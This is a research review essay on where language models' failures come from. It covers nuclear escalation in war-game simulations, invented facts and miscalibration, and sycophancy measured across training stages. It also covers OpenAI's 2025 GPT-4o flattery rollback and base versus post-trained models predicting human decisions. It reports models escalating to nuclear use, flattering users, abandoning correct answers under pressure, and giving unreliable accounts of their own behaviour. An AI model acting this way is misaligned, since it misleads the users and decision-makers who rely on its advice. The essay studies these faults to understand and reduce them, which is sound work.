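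Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this hypothesis. The details of the training are secret, and differences between the base models could also explain the pattern. Anthropic and Google also train their models on preferences, yet Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games and Gemini in 79%. If preference training restrained GPT-5.2, the cause must be something specific to OpenAI's version, such as what its raters rewarded.

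The effect of the deadline is also hard to isolate, because Payne built it into particular scenarios that differ in other ways. In one deadline scenario, the leaders read that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear strike and that hesitation means annihilation. In another, defeat means the execution of the government, and "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios threaten a loss of allies or status instead. The deadline itself probably matters, since GPT-5.2 also won all four games in the two deadline scenarios with lower stakes, a race for minerals and a territorial standoff. But even these scenarios differ from the open-ended ones in more than their time limits.

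The rules of the game also favour escalation. On each turn, the side that chooses the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ends the game. A strategic nuclear threat fully affects territory only after one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon. A side that makes a concession while its opponent presses on loses territory faster. The absence of concessions is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it would be in a game where a concession could end the crisis.

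Some summaries of the tournament differ from the paper, including Payne's own article for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026). The article describes GPT-5.2 annihilating Gemini in a sudden nuclear attack, but GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. The game includes random accidents that make a nuclear move more severe than intended, and both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, an accident had turned a lesser choice into an attack on cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose such an attack, and it did so once. Payne also writes that opponents de-escalated after 25% of tactical nuclear strikes. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level moves, including signalling, and the figure for tactical strikes is 18%.

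### One decision at a time

The 95% figure counts games, each of which contains many decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger test of single decisions, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 expert-written crises and 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, varying the country the model was advising. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of answers. Nuclear use alone was rarer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, 1.9% of the time.

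Counting games instead of decisions accounts for part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − (1 − 0.019)³¹ ≈ 45%

That is still well below 95%. The rest of the gap could come from the models, the scenarios or the rules, or from one side's escalation provoking the other's, which a single question cannot capture.

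Models can also choose extreme actions when they make only a single decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a ten-round game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. In one version, the model's side already held 55% of the resources to the opponent's 10% and would win without launching. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of that version. This counts against Payne's account, in which GPT-5.2 abandons restraint only when it faces defeat. However, Touchent told the models to win and mentioned no civilians or casualties, so the prompt bore little resemblance to the violent requests that raters penalise.

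The same model thus looks passive or reckless depending on the test:

| Test | Nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended games | Tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Tactical use in 100% of games |
| Touchent, last move when already winning | Launch in 100% of English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, single decisions | Threat or use within the 8–23% range of the eight models |

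The rows differ in what counts as a nuclear choice and in how many chances the model had to make one. Even so, a fixed tendency to escalate would not explain the difference between Payne's two kinds of game, nor would a fixed tendency toward restraint explain Touchent's result. Repeating a question can also change the answer. When Jensen and colleagues ran the same crisis prompt five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

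### The explanation from strategic writing

Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear war games, give the fullest version of the training-text explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments also overstate their resolve in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the published record would then learn an exaggerated picture of how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons.

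This is the wrong-target argument applied to war. Max Lamparth, who worked on the 2024 simulation, had already suggested a similar explanation in Carnegie Council's *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (2024), and added role-playing games to the likely sources. Payne also says one possible reason the models used tactical nuclear weapons so readily is Cold War writing that treated them as usable.

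Panda and Reddie call their explanation plausible but not proven. They also cite Payne for the idea that preference training produces escalation, but Payne hypothesizes that it produces restraint. Developers should weaken or change preference training if it causes escalation, but extend it to more situations if it holds escalation back.

Some evidence does suggest that models draw on what they have read. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, mention that when models played their Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game until then. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The scenarios were otherwise identical, so the models must have supplied the difference from what they had learned about the country. (The difference may be appropriate,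 since a sensible adviser might also treat North Korea's position as unusual.)

Touchent's main result is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often in Japanese than in English. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. A faulty translation could have caused this difference, so Touchent also kept the prompt in English and varied only the language in which the model had to reason. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and the deaths of millions, which the prompt never mentioned.

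Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims more closely than English writing does. Japanese has a prefix for things irradiated by the atomic bombs, and the Japanese Wikipedia has articles on irradiated pianos and streetcars that have no English counterpart. But Touchent could not inspect the models' training data, and Hiroshima did not appear in any model's reasoning. Post-training data also differ between languages, so the effect may not come from pretraining.

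Many of the models also showed no language effect. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language, and Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched nearly as often. These models were presumably trained on Japanese text too. If Japanese text restrains a model, it seems to do so only when the model is already close to not launching, and something else has to explain why Claude was close and GPT-5.2 was not. Later training is an obvious candidate, but differences between the companies' base models could also contribute.

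### Changing the settings and the instructions

Users cannot retrain a model, but they can change how they run it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of the 2024 simulation with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with little safety training. They tried lower temperatures and additions of fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, with ten runs of each version:

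| Version | Mean escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Advice from research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Lowering the temperature strengthened the fashionable recommendation in the business example but reduced escalation in the war game. The reduction suggests that many of the severe actions were unlikely choices that the sampler occasionally picked. Suppose a model gives a military build-up (4 points) a probability of 90% and a targeted attack (28 points) a probability of 10%. The expected score is 6.4 at temperature 1 and 4.3 at temperature 0.5, and it approaches 4 as the temperature approaches zero. The numbers are invented, but the measured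 scores fall in a similar way.

In the 2024 simulation, Rivera and colleagues ran Llama 2 Chat at a temperature of 0.5 and the other models at 1, so Llama's low score may be partly due to its lower temperature.

The instruction to consider de-escalation had the largest effect. It eliminated nuclear strikes, which had averaged 0.08 per nation per run. The advice from research, which summarised a review by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, on how adversaries misread military moves, had little effect. If the models escalated because they were trained on too little writing about restraint, this advice might have helped more, although 50 words can hardly make up for so much missing training data.

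Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support a narrower claim, because they tested one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A nation that waited for all 14 turns would score zero for escalation even if a neighbour occupied its capital. The model also escalated to some degree in every version, with a last-day score of about 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it.

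League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, changed the players' goals. Their game had two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. At first they also set their own aims, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. Then League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

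League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Payne's models chose from a menu of mostly hostile options and read scenarios that described backing down as a disaster, and either feature could produce escalation.

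Rivera and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale in their 2024 simulation by removing the nations' goals in ten further runs for each of three models. Without goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which had taken very few to begin with, did not change significantly. The mean escalation score did not change significantly for any of the three. Goals therefore seem to affect how often a model takes violent actions, but the models kept arming and posturing without them.

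Even if stated goals cause much of the escalation, the problem remains, because real users have goals. A government that asks for options in a border dispute will usually want to resolve it on its own terms. An adviser should be able to take that aim seriously and still warn that a nuclear strike would defeat it. But a model that launches a strike because victory is the only goal in its prompt is following its instructions too literally, which is a different fault from having learned that strong nations escalate.

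### What the comparisons can separate

An experiment isolates a cause when nothing else changes along with it. Most of the comparisons that bear on training fail this test:

| Comparison | Intended difference | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 | Post-training | History in the prompt, ability to follow the format |
| GPT-5.2 and its rivals | Post-training | Pretraining data, network design |
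| Games with and without a deadline | Time limit | Stakes and wording of the scenario |
| Three temperatures for Mistral | Temperature | Nothing |
| Mistral with added instructions | Wording of the prompt | Nothing |
| Claude reasoning in English and Japanese | Language | Nothing else in the prompt |
| Red with and without a set objective | Goal | Nothing intended, but only a few runs |

The causes these studies isolate are temperature and the wording or language of the prompt, all of which act after training. They can change a model's behaviour by half or more. This rules out the strongest version of the pretraining explanation for escalation, because a failure that followed inevitably from the training objective could not depend so heavily on a 50-word instruction. Pretraining could still supply a tendency that a prompt then strengthens or suppresses, but none of these experiments varied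 the strategic writing in a model's training data, or added and removed preference training while holding the rest constant.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to settle their own part of the dispute. It would test one model on four versions of the same scenario, with moves that are either free or picked from a menu, and goals that are either chosen by the model or set by the game. This would take a few hundred runs. If the model escalated only when the game set the goal, the earlier studies would mostly have measured the effects of their own rules. If it escalated in all four versions, the model would be the more likely source, but testing only one model would not show whether the tendency came from pretraining or post-training.

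## Where do confident errors and agreement with the user come from?

Researchers have measured invented facts and sycophancy at successive stages of training, which the war-game studies did not do for escalation. Some invention of facts is a mathematical consequence of pretraining, but much of the models' tendency to give in when a user objects appears only after pretraining.

### A limit for facts that appear once

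In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model must make errors of this kind even if every sentence in its training text is true.

The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A base model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability, and anything above a certain threshold counts as "true". If it misjudges a share m of the statements, then

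error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model writes something false, V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of false ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model's statements exceed the threshold and how often statements in the training text do. If δ is not close to zero, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the pretraining loss, so training tends to push δ toward zero.

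Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has read. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how many it has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people who appear in it only once, then roughly 20% of further statements will concern people who don't appear in it at all. For a training set of N examples in which a share s are facts that appear once, Kalai and colleagues show that, with at least 99% probability,

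error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s at 20%, δ at zero and a billion examples, the model must get at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. With 10 million examples the minimum falls to 15.3%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum above zero. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't include prompts or the option of abstaining.

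A base model doesn't just write "I don't know" when it doesn't know someone's birthday, because people who write about birthdays usually know them. Suppose it gave "I don't know" a probability of 99% for an unfamiliar person and divided the other 1% among the dates. Each time the text then stated a date, the loss would be higher by log 100, or about 4.6, than if the model had divided all its probability among the dates. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to state a date as often as informed writers do. The example of the expert who always opened the right box is similar, because there too a model imitated someone who knew more than it did.

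Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. After pretraining, a model can avoid them by abstaining. For example, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never invents anything. It would predict text very badly, with a large δ, but this wouldn't harm the user.

The proof also does not depend on the order in which a model writes its tokens. Unlike the argument from compounding errors, it applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of its training text, including one that produces a whole document at once. It therefore supports the pretraining explanation only as a claim about the loss, not as a claim about writing one token at a time.

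For the appliance maker, the theorem covers details such as the capacity of a rival's factory, if a trade magazine reported it once. It doesn't cover the choice between low cost and a premium product, which depends on reasoning as well as isolated facts. Some factual errors also have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model rather than missing knowledge.

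### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave some.

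The paper's remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than t sure. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper lists two, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

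Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not test the argument by training a model under each scheme. Benchmarks also affect a model only through what developers choose to optimise. The incentive acts more directly in outcome training, where a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer has the same effect as the tests. In both cases, the remedy needs a known right answer, which a high-stakes judgement lacks.

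### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. In 2023 OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The base model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

The earlier formula for preference training suggests why. Suppose a calibrated base model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and a developer sets each answer's reward equal to its chance of being right, 0.7 or 0.3. If β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, is 0.1, training multiplies the 7-to-3 odds by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, and raises the first answer's probability to 99%. The model is still more likely to give the better answer, but that answer's probability no longer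 matches its 70% chance of being right.

Later studies mostly find that preference training has this effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models descended from Mistral-7B and finds that the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, the variant of preference training used for Olmo 3. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), instruction tuning gave a small Qwen model good calibration, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation on the same data made calibration worse. That model had already been post-trained, though, so the result doesn't compare any of these methods with a base model.

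The evidence on instruction tuning is less consistent. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, regardless of the instruction data used. The results may differ because *Know When You're Wrong* trained models on correct answers to the kinds of task it tested, whereas general instruction data differ a good deal from exam questions. A loss that rewards accurate probabilities on one kind of text does not necessarily produce them on another.

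Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) improved it on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions by using the model's own confidence as the reward. Base models also aren't calibrated in every situation. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, they were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. Results from exam questions therefore may not apply to long strategic advice.

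The owner of a firm also reads the model's words, not its token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports earlier work finding that the confidence an instruction-tuned model states in words is better calibrated than its probabilities. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

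### Do base models agree with the user?

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic examined agreement with the user. They gave models a short biography in which a user stated an opinion, then asked for the models' own views. Larger models sided with the user more often. The amount of preference training made little difference, and models with none also tended to agree with the user.

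In the 2023 post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran one of these tests on OpenAI's models. A model with no tendency to agree would side with the user 50% of the time. Two large base models, davinci and davinci-002, did so 54% of the time, and a commenter from OpenAI reported 57% for the base version of GPT-4. Only some of the later, tuned models clearly sided with the user.

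Readers of the post looked for a flaw in the comparison. One suggested that the two teams had computed agreement differently, but the other method gave much the same result. Slightly changing the end of the prompt moved the figures by only a few points. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's supposed base model had already had some fine-tuning, which Perez denied. The remaining suggestion, which nobody outside the two companies can check, was that agreement depends on the training text and the kind of document the prompt resembles, since people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others.

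Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers have mixed up deferring to a claim in the prompt with abandoning an answer already given when the user objects. They tested for both behaviours in 13 versions of open models, including four base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They also separated how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer 20%, a lead of log(60/20), or 1.10. After the user writes "I think the answer is B", where B is the wrong answer, the probabilities become 30% and 50%. The lead is now −0.51, so the claim has moved it by 1.61. A model that started at 98% and 0.5% has a lead of 5.28, and the same shift would reduce it to 3.67, leaving its answer unchanged. Counting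 only changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic, although the claim moved both by the same amount.

Every base model moved towards the claim, and moved further for a professor than for a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of such claims across all the families and four sets of questions. The base model and the released model built from it ranked the claims the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning that B was one of the options produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's endorsement did, so much of the effect was not deference.

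When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could do the task mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base model. Most released models abandoned over half of their low-confidence answers and between 6 and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named a wrong alternative in a reply, the post-trained models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence was in the original prompt.

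Preference training cannot explain all of this. In the Tülu 3 family, the instruction-tuned version gave way to the user most often, and preference training then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, every training stage made it worse. The Llama 3.1 base model also switched about half its answers when the user named an alternative. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which smaller base models abandoned answers about half the time when merely challenged.

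*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a stronger conclusion from some of the same models. The researchers counted the correct answers that models changed after seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's guess, an irrelevant fact or a wrong worked example. The base version of Llama 3.1 changed 11 answers, while the post-trained version changed about 5,950. Four of the five base models changed less than 4% as many answers as their post-trained versions.

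| Source | Test | Result for base models |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Siding with the user's stated opinion | Common in large Anthropic models |
| *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* | The same | Slight in OpenAI models |
| Yao and colleagues | Shift towards a claim in the prompt | Present in all four |
| Yao and colleagues | Dropping an answer after a bare objection | Uncommon |
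| Gupta and colleagues | Number of answers changed by a cue | Rare in four of five |

The results disagree partly because most of the cues in Gupta and colleagues' tests were not claims by a user. In the base models' internal activity, they found a much clearer trace of the user's guess than of the other cues, which fits the deference that Yao and colleagues measured.

But the findings still conflict on how often a guess in the prompt changes a base model's answer. Base models' answers are less stable, so the same guess should change more of them, and Yao and colleagues found that it did. Gupta and colleagues found hardly any changes. Their main comparison uses counts rather than rates, so a base model that answered few questions correctly at first would have few answers to change. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not a ratio as extreme as 11 to 5,950.

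Qwen 2.5 was the exception among their base models, changing 50% more answers than its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether this explained the exception.

### How a reward for agreement grows

Sharma and colleagues, in 2023, found that people who compare answers tend to prefer one that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a taste makes a trained model more sycophantic. Suppose the user believes something false and the starting model agrees with probability p. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, where r is the reward, and M₀ the same average over answers that correct the user. After ideal preference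 training, the probability of agreeing is

p′ = p · M₁ / (p · M₁ + (1 − p) · M₀)

Agreement therefore increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Suppose the appliance maker wrongly believes that customers will pay double for its kettles, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer half a point above every correction. With β at 0.5, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 54% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time would agree 2.7% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model with high confidence in the correct answer is nearly immune. That holds only if the optimization is weak, because with β at 0.1 the same two models would agree 98% and 60% of the time.

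They then checked whether real reward models have this bias. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

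Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained on the rewards was more sycophantic overall than its instruction-tuned predecessor. Subtracting a penalty for endorsing a false belief could correct the reward, but a program would first have to recognise both the endorsement and the falsehood, and nobody can yet tell whether a belief about next year's kettle prices is false.

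A 2025 ChatGPT update shows the effect of rewards on a model in public use. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also from OpenAI, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

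OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Because the trial measured whether users were pleased, it was unlikely to detect a model that pleased them too much. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block the release.

This is good evidence that the balance of rewards can increase or reduce sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about any single reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including memory and newer data, and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also said that post-training had restrained sycophancy before the update, much as preference training did in Tülu 3.

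### Models that name their error and repeat it

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. In *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (2025), the physician and researcher Alejandro Jadad studied conversations about decisions that nobody could check in advance. Jadad discussed three business ventures with seven systems, including ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. The ventures were a company with a single founder and AI agents, housing for older people on middle incomes, and a fund for start-ups that address loneliness.

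Each system first received a prompt of about 4,000 words that told it to challenge its partner and not to flatter or make things up. This worked only briefly. Jadad had to add a seven-step routine and watch for relapses every few exchanges, and the conversations still deteriorated as they grew longer. The paper calls the failures architectural and lists reward-based training, token-by-token prediction and a lack of memory among the causes.

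The follow-up, *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It* (Jadad, 2026), covered an investment worth millions, the diagnosis of a child's skin condition and answers for a public interview. It again used seven systems through their ordinary user interfaces. Jadad reports the same sequence in all of them. The model began well and then made an error. When Jadad named the error, the model described it accurately and promised to change, but then repeated it in a more elaborate form.

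In the investment case, a model drew up partnerships and a route to market before anyone had established that customers would buy. Jadad told it to test demand first. It agreed and described how to do so, but in the same reply went back to designing the company. After promising again to focus on demand, it wrote an investor pitch that praised the team's discipline. In the interview case, a model invented details of Jadad's life even though it had tools to look them up.

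These failures are recognisable, and the investment case resembles what an appliance maker might encounter. But one person designed the scenarios, held the conversations, decided what counted as an error and classified the replies. The instructions also varied somewhat between systems. Jadad presents the work as a qualitative case series that can suggest hypotheses but not test causes. The published excerpts are reconstructions that keep the key statements word for word.

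The scheme for classifying errors also left a model few ways to succeed. In the clinical case, Jadad withheld the treatment history and then faulted the model for not asking about it. In the interview case, asking whether to search for facts or wait for more context counted as "burden shifting". Continuing without an answer could count as invention or "solution drift".

Even the accurate admissions of error are hard to interpret, because Jadad always told the model that it had made an error. The models in Yao and colleagues' study often abandoned correct answers after an objection that gave no reason, so a model might well have admitted to an error it had not made. If Jadad had also made false accusations at random, the replies would have shown whether the models detected their mistakes or just agreed with the criticism.

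### Why a model's explanation of itself is weak evidence

After several rounds, Jadad asked the models what was causing the pattern. Their answers often attributed it to their training or design. One answer was that, in the moment of writing, "the helpfulness optimization dominates". Jadad treats these answers as consistent with a structural cause that conversation cannot change.

A language model can describe how developers train language models because its training data includes text about the subject, not because it remembers being trained. In much of that text, preference training is given as the reason models tend to please users, so a model would probably repeat this explanation whether or not it was true of the failure at hand. Suppose a model attributes a failure to its training 90% of the time when training is the cause and 80% of the time when something else is. Someone who initially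 thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability that training was the cause from 50% to only 53% after reading the model's explanation.

Jadad's question also came after the models had been told repeatedly that they were stuck in a loop. A sycophantic model would probably accept that description and offer a deep cause to match, so the confession may be another example of the failure it was meant to explain. One system had said that a pressure to produce a coherent story overrode its use of tools such as web search. But when Jadad asked another what was preventing it from searching the web, it replied that nothing was, and searched.

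Gupta and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that the reasoning a model writes out often fails to reflect what determined its answer. If a model's account of a single answer is unreliable, its account of months of training deserves even less trust. Jadad similarly concedes in the 2025 paper that trust must rest on how systems behave rather than on their reports about their internal states.

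Even if the models were right, the word "architectural" would not settle the dispute, because the 2026 paper uses it to cover the type of model, the training objective and the later training that shapes behaviour, which includes both explanations. Jadad's hypothesis leans towards post-training, since it predicts that only models trained on human preferences will fall into the loop. The studies cannot test that prediction because all seven systems were finished commercial products, not base models.

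## What changes when the same model is compared before and after post-training?

Developers of open models often publish a base model alongside the chat model they built from it. Researchers can give both the same task, and any difference in their results must come from post-training or from how the two models handle the prompt.

### Predicting what people do

The largest comparison of this kind, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), tested how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round strategic games. (Eilam Shapira is not the Itai Shapira who studied sycophancy.) In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller sees whether a product is good and sends a message to a buyer, who decides whether to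 pay. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange prices, and either can leave for another partner. The other games were ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which a table of payoffs gives the result of each pair of moves.

The models predicted people's decisions instead of playing themselves. Each received the rules and the history up to a person's decision, followed by the start of an answer with only the decision missing. The researchers read the probabilities of the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", directly from the model, so temperature had no effect. They then correlated these probabilities with what people had done. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the model tended to expect the opposite of what people did.

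They excluded a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available decisions, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. The base model predicted better in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The last two rows of the table come from separate datasets of single decisions.

| Task | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
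| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the main comparison, the base models received plain text and the post-trained models received their usual chat format. This difference doesn't explain the base models' lead, which was 5.0 to 1 when both received the same plain prompt and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. The exclusions don't explain it either, since the base models led by 380 to 100 without them.

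A model could win a comparison without predicting people's decisions accurately. Only four of the 235 comparisons included a model with a correlation of at least 0.5, which would account for a quarter of the variation in those decisions. Post-trained models could even be much worse than uninformative. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.35, and the post-trained version had a correlation of −0.36.

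Perhaps the post-trained models were answering as good players would, instead of predicting what the participant did. The researchers checked this in bargaining and negotiation by telling the models to predict a person's decision. With that prompt, the base models won 105 of 108 comparisons.

The base models had an advantage only once the players had a history. In the first round, the post-trained models predicted better, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round onwards, the base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model away from how people behave and towards how they are supposed to behave. The two are similar in a single simple decision, but over several rounds people bluff, retaliate and respond to what the other player did earlier.

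"How people are supposed to behave" can refer to two conflicting standards. Raters may reward answers that are fair and cooperative, but for the one-shot games the researchers used the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with an average of 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, so raters' preference for cooperation can't explain why post-training moved predictions closer to the equilibrium. The researchers also suggest that post-training reinforces textbook answers, which would explain the change better because textbooks cover these games thoroughly.

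None of this measures the quality of advice. A model could predict retaliation accurately and still recommend provoking it. But advice about an opponent is only as good as the forecast behind it. Suppose the appliance maker and a supplier are dividing a saving of $100,000, and the supplier has already rejected one low offer. The owner can now offer $20,000 or $40,000:

| Offer to supplier | Acceptance if any profit will do | Owner's expected gain | Acceptance by an offended supplier | Owner's expected gain |
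|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 90% | $72,000 | 30% | $24,000 |
| $40,000 | 95% | $57,000 | 80% | $48,000 |

An adviser who expects the supplier to accept any profitable offer recommends the low one. If that offer offends the supplier, the advice halves the owner's expected gain, even though the adviser's arithmetic is correct. These figures are invented. The study shows that post-training usually weakens a skill that strategic advice depends on, but it does not show that post-trained models err in this particular direction.

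*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss across a wider set of psychology experiments. It tested the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on records from 208,021 participants. Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving.

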